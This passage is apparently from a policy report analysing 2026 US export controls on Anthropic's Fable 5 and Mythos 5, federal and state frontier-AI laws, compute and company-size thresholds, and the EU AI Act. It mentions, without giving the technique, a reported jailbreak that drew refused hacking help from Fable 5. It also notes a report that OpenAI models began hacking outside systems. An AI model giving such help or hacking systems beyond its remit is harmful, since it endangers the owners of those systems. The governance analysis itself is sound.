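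CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening and said it had to do so to comply. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. Checking the nationality of that many users overnight would have been extremely difficult. Reddie suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, since it made all of Anthropic's customers feel the order's effects. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), told developers to consider whether they now needed controls based on users' nationality.

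#### The reported weakness

The administration gave its reasons outside the letter. According to the government's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had warned officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Reddie adds that an Amazon researcher was the source and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information on. The fear was that attackers could use the technique to get help with hacking that Fable 5 was supposed to refuse.

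Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws, all already known. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find these flaws without any jailbreak. It also repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

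The claim about GPT-5.5 is plausible, since outside tests in the spring had put that model close to Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish evidence that others could check. A demonstration on minor flaws also does not show what a skilled attacker could achieve with the same technique and a stronger model. If Anthropic was right, however, the controls gave the public very little protection, because an attacker could have switched to GPT-5.5.

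Anthropic also argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to every company. Reddie thinks no developer can yet make a model impossible to misuse, so a government that required this might have to do without useful frontier models. This is a strong objection to recalling a model over any jailbreak, but a weaker one if officials acted because this jailbreak was unusually serious or because Anthropic had dismissed the warning. The government had not published its criteria, so nobody outside the talks could tell which standard it had applied.

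#### How the controls ended

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress". He also dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the controls.

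Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government's main concern was who used the model, because Mythos 5 went only to organisations that officials had approved, while anyone could buy access to Fable 5. But the approved organisations were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), so allies had to wait. Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the controls ended it within days. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security".

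The Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks of controlled technology reaching people who should not have it. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards. According to a letter described by DW, the company had also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. None of these statements includes a test that other developers could apply to their own models.

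### Due process and motive

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that the episode was a serious problem even if the danger was real. The government was apparently caught by surprise and fell back on powers not designed for AI, and its use of them may have been legally questionable. He also writes that Anthropic got no due process.

Anthropic did get some process. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, officials met the company within three days, and the dispute ended in less than three weeks, much faster than most lawsuits. But Anthropic received no detailed reasons in writing, was given the evidence only verbally, and had no published standard for what repairs would be enough. When a danger is urgent, regulators in other fields sometimes act before hearing from the company, and a publicly available hacking tool could be such a danger. Even then, regulators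 can state what the danger is when they act.

In the statement announcing the suspension, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Because Anthropic wants such a law, it has an obvious interest in describing the alternative as unfair. But its complaint about written reasons and published standards matches the public record.

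Without stated reasons, the government's motives were also hard to judge. It was reasonable to suspect that the export controls were partly a punishment, but the evidence does not establish this. Earlier in 2026 the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", making it the first US company to receive that designation, and the two were still fighting over it in court. On 5 June a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Chatham House notes that some experts saw this as a response to the same dispute. However, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos at the time, and the government was also putting pressure on OpenAI. If the government had published its criteria, it would have been better able to rule out retaliation.

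### GPT-5.6 and consistent treatment

In late June OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of trusted partners. According to Chatham House, it reportedly did so at the government's request after officials raised security concerns. Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews of its model unsustainable.

For a few days, only selected partners could use the newest models of both companies, and in this respect the government treated the two rivals alike. But Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using, under threat of penalties, while OpenAI delayed one that most customers had never tried. Timing may explain much of this difference, since Fable 5 was already on sale when Amazon raised the alarm.

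Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI could in principle have refused. But a company cannot easily challenge an informal request or know when it has ended, because the request may come with no legal basis, no way to apply for permission and no formal withdrawal. Lutnick's letter included the first two, and he later withdrew the controls formally.

The clearest sign of unequal treatment is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, even though Anthropic claimed that this older model had the ability that prompted the controls on Fable 5. If the claim is correct, the government restricted only one of two models with that ability. Officials may have had good reasons to treat them differently, such as Fable 5's greater overall ability, but they did not state them publicly.

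The government was also inconsistent over time. On 2 June Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. On 12 June Lutnick required a licence, and by the end of the month he had dropped the requirement. Chatham House argues that such volatility confuses markets and deters investors. It adds that restricting foreign access shuts out allied countries' safety institutes, whose tests help establish how dangerous a model is. A defender could fairly reply that restrictions should end once a company has repaired the problem, but other developers can learn from a repair only if they know what it was.

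### The unpublished August framework

The framework promised in the June order could have addressed some of these complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to it at a White House meeting with officials on 4 August. The administration did not plan to publish the rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), so the public knows them only through people familiar with the talks.

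The framework lets a developer volunteer a nearly finished model for a review of up to 30 days by officials from several agencies. It reportedly covers closed models that show state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. If so, even the companies at the briefing could not be sure which of their models were covered.

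During the review, the developer has to keep the model in a secure environment, keep detailed records of who uses it, and limit its own employees' access. The framework could therefore delay release and also restrict the developer's internal use of the model for a month, including its use in building the next one.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to do well on them, and detailed hacking tests might help attackers. But officials could publish the definition of a covered model without revealing any test. They could also explain how they choose the trusted partners, who get better defences and a head start on their competitors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that campaigns for enforceable AI rules, compared the framework to a rulebook that only the companies can read, and argued that rules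 meant to protect the public cannot work that way.

Smaller developers and those that publish open-weight models worried about the commercial effects, because only a handful of companies attended the briefing and open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Some open-weight developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". But being left out also spares open-weight developers a delay of up to 30 days, which could help them catch up. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the customer, since a bank may care much more about government approval than a start-up looking for the cheapest model.

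The framework also offers less protection because it leaves out open-weight models. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish open-weight models not far behind the best American ones, and these models worry Washington most, according to Nolan. The framework would therefore slow the companies most willing to cooperate, while attackers could still use strong alternatives.

#### Whether a voluntary review is a licence

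Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Bullock had already used almost the same words about the June export controls. Thierer fears burdensome regulation, whereas Bullock wants Congress to pass a well-designed safety law.

Developers can legally decline the review, and the June order gives officials no power to stop a release if they dislike what they find. But a voluntary review can work much like a licence when refusing it is risky. After June, every American developer knew that the Commerce Department could cut off its foreign users within hours and without publishing a reason. A company that skipped the review and then ran into trouble could expect little sympathy. The threat is strongest for developers of closed models with many foreign customers, so even an informal licence would affect companies unequally.

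Representative Lori Trahan objected to the security agencies' role and wanted a civilian agency to do the work, where people could see and question its decisions. She is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. The NSA has expertise in hacking that few civilian agencies can match, which is a reason to involve it in the tests, but that expertise does not by itself justify letting the NSA decide alone, or in secret, which products face review.

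### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By late September the government was again dealing with several companies at once. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* (Martinez, 2026) lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI among the signatories. The chipmaker Nvidia also signed. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, was not one of the six.

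The one-page Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). These include the companies' own safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The signatories accepted the same promises, so the Accord treated them far more evenly than the export controls had treated Anthropic.

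Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The reported terms concern how companies supervise their models, and none lets the government stop a release. As with a private pact between the firms in the worked example, each signatory can still gain by breaking the Accord. The audits could discourage that, but only if someone outside the company learns the results.

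The administration defended self-regulation as a deliberate choice. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing". Companies know their own models best, and a one-page promise can take effect much sooner than a statute. But on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal monitoring is of little use if managers can ignore it, so self-regulation would depend mostly on the independent audits and board oversight.

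The signatories left room for stricter rules by referring vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

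## Which developers and models the rules would cover

The White House Accord covers only the six companies that signed it. A law must also cover developers that would not sign up voluntarily, so lawmakers need a written test of who is covered. The test can be based on the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company that trained it, or what the model can do. LawAI, a legal research group, advised California's policymakers to consider how well a definition tracks risk, how hard it is to get around, how clear it is and how easily officials can change it.

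### What each test catches and misses

Training compute is the clearest test. A threshold of 10^26 FLOPs covers every developer that trains at that scale, including one with no customers. But it misses dangerous models trained with less compute and includes harmless ones that exceed it. LawAI considers a compute threshold an excellent initial filter and recommends complementing it with capability evaluations.

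Company size is also easy to check, because firms already keep accounts. A size test spares start-ups, but it ignores what their models can do. Tests based on revenue and on spending would cover different companies, since a lab can spend billions on research for years before it sells anything. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but research spending is a better guide to what it might build.

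Defining coverage by capability comes closest to the purpose of the rules. For example, a law could cover any model that can take over a simulated company network, whoever built it. But no one would know whether the law applied to a model until it had been tested. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. It adds that such abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

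Lawmakers can combine compute and capability criteria. *RTFB*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, reviews a proposed federal bill that placed any system trained with at least 10^24 FLOPs in a medium-concern tier, and any system with a capability that could pose major security risks in a higher one. Under the bill, a developer could not escape the rules altogether by failing to test its system's capabilities.

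### The thresholds compared

Most current laws and proposals combine compute with company size.

| Rule | Training compute | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework (proposal) | Over 10^25 FLOPs | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue **or** over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| FRONTIER Act, base tier (bill) | Over 10^26 | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier (bill) | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue **and** at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
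| FRONTIER Act, very large tier (bill) | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue **and** at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties |
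| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | No test |

Anthropic (2026) would cover a developer that passes the compute test and either of the size tests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has stricter criteria for its upper tiers. A large developer must have both earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion, and a very large developer must likewise pass both tests for its tier. A company that passes only one of a tier's tests stays in a lower tier. The bill was still in committee when LegiScan recorded its status in *US HB9925*.

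The thresholds also cover different periods. The FRONTIER Act adds up three years of revenue and AI spending, so its large tier starts at an average of about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending a year. A company could enter that tier with far less revenue than the three state laws require for their main duties. The very large tier starts at an average of about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in AI spending a year. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI and adjusts the amount for inflation, while the FRONTIER Act counts all revenue of the developer and its affiliates.

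The EU's rule is the only one in the table that ultimately rests on capability. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", though its developer can try to rebut that presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as covered.

All these rules place duties mainly on developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have placed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power.

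### Four invented developers

Four hypothetical companies show how the thresholds work. Each has had steady yearly figures for three years, earns all its revenue from AI, and offers its models in both the United States and the EU.

- Atlas, a giant, has trained a model with 10^27 FLOPs. It earns $20 billion a year and spends $15 billion a year on AI research and development.
- Birch, a research lab, has used 3 × 10^26 FLOPs. It earns nothing and spends $4 billion a year.
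- Cedar, a mid-sized firm, has used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOPs. It earns $200 million a year and spends $300 million.
- Dune, a small lab that publishes open-weight models, has used 4 × 10^24 FLOPs. It earns $5 million a year and spends $20 million.

| Rule | Atlas | Birch | Cedar | Dune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered, because of its spending | Not covered | Not covered |
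| FRONTIER Act | Very large tier | Base tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Main duties in California, New York and Illinois | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU presumption | Applies | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |

A revenue threshold misses developers like Birch, which may be able to build models as dangerous as Atlas's but is exempt from the state laws' main duties because it sells nothing. An earlier federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, had the same weakness. It defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

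The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft and partly closes the gap. Its base tier covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs, regardless of revenue. Birch would have to publish a report with each new model it deploys and tell the government about serious incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the government could also issue an emergency restriction order against any frontier developer, so Birch's lack of revenue would not exempt it. California's law similarly places some lighter duties on every developer above 10^26 FLOPs.

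But part of the gap remains. Birch spends $12 billion in three years, more than the very large tier requires, yet it stays in the base tier because it has no revenue. If meeting either the spending test or the revenue test were enough, Birch would be in the top tier. Instead, it would enter the large tier only once its three-year revenue passed $50 million, and the very large tier only above $5 billion. Birch's tier matters most if it keeps its model for internal use. The bill requires a public report only when a developer deploys a model to others, and only large developers must regularly send the government a summary of the risks from internal use. A secretive lab with no customers would therefore have to send the government little beyond incident reports.

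Cedar is just over the 10^25 threshold but too small for Anthropic's framework, so only the EU's presumption applies to it. Dune is below every compute threshold. If it gave its model the hacking ability of a much larger one, only a capability test or a special designation by the European Commission would bring it under the rules.

### Why compute thresholds age

A threshold set at a fixed number of FLOPs covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model with 10^26 FLOPs takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. Halving the price of computing would halve the cost of reaching the threshold. Firms well behind the leaders will eventually cross it, even though their models are no more dangerous than before.

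A threshold that covers too many weak models can also miss dangerous ones as training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOPs today would take about 6.7 × 10^25 next year, below the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the state laws. After three years it would take about 7.4 × 10^24, below Anthropic's threshold and the EU's as well.

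Developers can also improve a model without much more training. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's 2024 o1 models, which worked through problems at length before answering. The small version, o1-mini, was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, but it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Letting such a model think for longer makes it better at many tasks, and a threshold based on training compute does not count that extra computing.

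It is also debatable which computing should count toward the threshold. Developers use AI models to write training data for other models, restart failed training runs and test techniques that turn out not to work. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this question and warn that companies may arrange their accounts to stay just below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act settles part of it by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, but does not mention the computing used to produce synthetic data.

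Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but not lower them. Raising them would help if cheap computing brought in too many harmless models. But if efficient training produced dangerous models below 10^26 FLOPs, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. This is a serious flaw, because the same section of the bill tells the under secretary to choose thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk.

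Anthropic's more flexible framework would have an agency review the criteria every year, and it says a capability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models take less computing to train. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an earlier version of that bill also covered a model below 10^26 FLOPs if it was likely to match the performance of a 2024 model above that line. This test would have kept up with better training methods, but developers and officials would have had to agree on what a typical 2024 model could do.

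### Whether smaller firms should be exempt

The main argument for an exemption is that many compliance costs are fixed. If audits and paperwork cost each developer $5 million a year, Atlas would spend 0.025% of its revenue on them, Cedar 2.5% and Dune all of it. Such costs could keep new competitors out of the market. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it argued that start-ups are less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* (2025) suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, a fifth of the figure in the company's 2026 framework.

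Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses only on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill's base tier has no exemption for small firms, so this is true only as long as few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOPs.

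David Sacks thinks a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would cover too many companies. In October he attacked a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he said that leading models take about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times more, and that rich companies can absorb the costs of regulation more easily than their smaller rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

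Sacks is right that 10^25 is no longer the frontier, and a rule based on that number alone would burden firms like Cedar. But the size test in Anthropic's June framework excludes Cedar. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED wrote that a handful of promising start-ups might meet it, given how much money frontier AI now takes. Those few are probably the start-ups most likely to build dangerous models, so covering them fits the purpose of the rules.

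The safety argument for common rules is also an argument against exemptions, since equally capable models carry equal risk. Exempting small companies does little harm while dangerous models cost billions to develop, but it becomes riskier as that cost falls. Lawmakers can reduce the conflict between limiting risk and sparing small companies by scaling the paperwork to a company's size while keeping the power to restrict a dangerous model the same for everyone. The FRONTIER Act does this for firms above 10^26 FLOPs, but firms below that threshold are subject to neither the paperwork nor the power to restrict models.

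### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that the law should cover large AI companies rather than particular models or uses. Their sample definition has no compute test and includes anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would cover Birch, and officials would rarely need to update the spending threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

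Once a law applies to a developer, rules for the whole company can address dangers that do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign state steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run many small models that each fall below the compute threshold but are dangerous together. Company-wide rules can also avoid disputes over when a modified model counts as new, since the company can report on all its models at regular intervals. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, needs a separate regulation to define a "substantial modification".

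Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A drug usually stays the same after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve each product. But a bank's failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Hosted AI models resemble financial products in this respect, because the developer can change the filters or the model at any time. The comparison works less well for open-weight models.

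One objection is that a company could avoid the rules by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected firms as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together to prevent this.

They take more seriously the objection that rules for the largest companies will miss much of the risk if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers. They would still want such rules, because the most advanced developers would pose risks of their own, but they admit they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier. They also accept that a law could use a compute test to decide which companies it covers and then regulate each company's conduct as a whole. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act both come close to this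 hybrid.

A company test is also of limited use in deciding whether to restrict access to a model. It can identify which companies must have safety procedures, but a single company may have dozens of harmless models and one that is too dangerous to release. To restrict only that one, officials still have to judge the model itself.

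## What laws in force require before release

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, but none of them requires officials to assess a model before customers can use it. Developers must publish documents about how they manage risk, and they then decide whether to release the model. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

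### The three state laws

The state laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten matters, such as how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it reviews its safeguards before deploying a model. The law sets no minimum standard for those safeguards.

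The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. Every developer above 10^26 FLOPs must give basic facts, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Since the report can come out with the model, the public may first learn of the risks on the day customers get access.

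Restricted releases also count as deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The members of Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to repair their own software, so a programme of that kind would probably require a report. Internal use does not require one, but a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months.

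The final text of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeats these duties with some additions. So does SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report at release | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
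| Published framework | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Filing with the state before operating there | None | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Yearly independent audit | None | None | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
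| Power to stop a release as too dangerous | None | None | None |

Wilson Sonsini notes that most of the Illinois law takes effect in 2027, with the framework and audit duties following a year later. During the first year, a large developer's release report must summarise assessments made under its framework, even though Illinois does not yet require it to have one. In practice the developer will already have a framework because California requires one.

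The filing rule looks most like a licence. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers owners, addresses and contact persons, and the rule does not let officials reject it on the ground that a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

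The Illinois audit is more demanding. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. However, the auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main fines, and the penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A lab with huge spending and no revenue, like Birch in the earlier example, must publish the basic report but can't be fined under those clauses for failing to do so.

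Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore calls them a de facto national standard. They will remain one unless federal law displaces them.

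### The bans that lawmakers dropped

Legislators in California and New York had first passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its "kill switch" rule would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after strong industry opposition.

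In his veto message, as quoted by CSIS, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This is a good argument for a capability test, but it does not explain why SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the ban. That law also covers only models trained with very large amounts of computing.

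New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar prohibition. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the prohibition among the main differences from California's bill. An early State Senate print of the bill shows how such a ban could work. Some details changed before the bill passed, but National Law Review confirms that the ban remained.

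| | Early print of RAISE (2025) | Final RAISE text (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such rule |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Developer describes and follows its own |
| Meaning of "deploy" | Using the model or making it available to others | Making it available to others |
| Harm in question | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
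| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders against a developer | Attorney general may seek them | No provision |

Under the early print, the developer would still have decided first whether to release a model, without needing an official's approval. But the attorney general could have asked a court to block the deployment, and the court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. The ban would also have covered some internal use, because "deploy" included the developer's own use of the model for purposes other than developing or testing it.

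The final law's definition of harm is broader in one respect. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), an earlier text counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, while the final text requires only that the developer materially contributed to it. However, the definition now determines what developers must assess and report, no longer what they may release.

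When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, she had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, which she signed in March 2026. In a memorandum at the December signing, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she justified the changes by writing that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. The final version was a compromise with the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

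The industry had campaigned against New York's frontier model bill. The AI Alliance, an industry group, argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products and might stop offering advanced models in the state, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes to the bill followed pressure from technology companies.

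Hochul's complaint fits the release ban well. The early version of the bill never defined "unreasonable", so a developer could hardly predict what a court would consider unreasonable. Legislators could have fixed this vagueness by defining the term or letting an agency define it, but they deleted the ban instead. Industry pressure probably explains part of that choice.

### The European route

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which include practically every frontier model. These rules additionally require developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. CSIS notes that the Act words these duties broadly and leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice.

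The actual limit on release is in the Code, under which a signatory may put a model on the EU market only after judging the model's risk acceptable. The signatory must first fully assess the model's systemic risks and take measures against them, and must expect the risk to stay acceptable after release. A developer that has not signed must still meet the Act's four duties but has not made this commitment.

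Signatories judge the risk themselves, but the Code also requires an outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find suitable experts. Industry groups thought even this requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) compares the Act to European product-safety law, in which a manufacturer may declare that its own product meets the requirements, but notes that general-purpose AI does not fit this pattern perfectly.

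After a model is released, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand access to it and evaluate it. Article 93 of the EU AI Act then allows the Commission to request that the developer reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. None of the three state laws contains a power like this. Developers can still launch a model without waiting for the Commission's approval, so the Act does not create a licensing system.

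The possible fines are also much larger, at up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. According to CMS's timetable, the Commission gained the power to impose them on these developers on 2 August 2026. Atlas, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue, could be fined up to $600 million. A two-in-three chance of incurring that fine would produce the $400 million expected penalty in the worked example.

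However, CMS doubted that the Act covered Mythos Preview. The Act applies to models on the EU market and to systems whose output people use in the EU, but it may not cover a model that Europeans cannot access and that someone elsewhere uses to hack European computers. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and CMS thought Anthropic could probably have relied on this exemption. In the spring, it was unclear whether the AI Office had access to the model.

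The best-known restrictions of 2026, on Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra, all had stated causes other than EU law, so they provide no evidence that it has kept a frontier model from the market. The law could still have had an effect, since a developer might strengthen its safeguards or postpone a European launch without saying why.

### Comparable restrictions or comparable paperwork

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. The law makes competition more even in one sense, because a large company can no longer save money by skipping the framework or the report. But the much larger cost of keeping a profitable model off the market still falls only on companies that choose to do so.

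The state laws come closest to restricting a release when they fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Suppose Atlas's framework rules out releasing any model that can take over a company's network unless it has strong filters, while a rival's framework promises only that managers will consider the test results. If both release such a model with weak filters, only Atlas breaks the law. This gives both companies a reason to promise less.

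Atlas could also rewrite its framework, much as Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it could not lawfully mislead the public about the risks. Those duties might embarrass a company that weakened its rules, but they would not prevent it from doing so.

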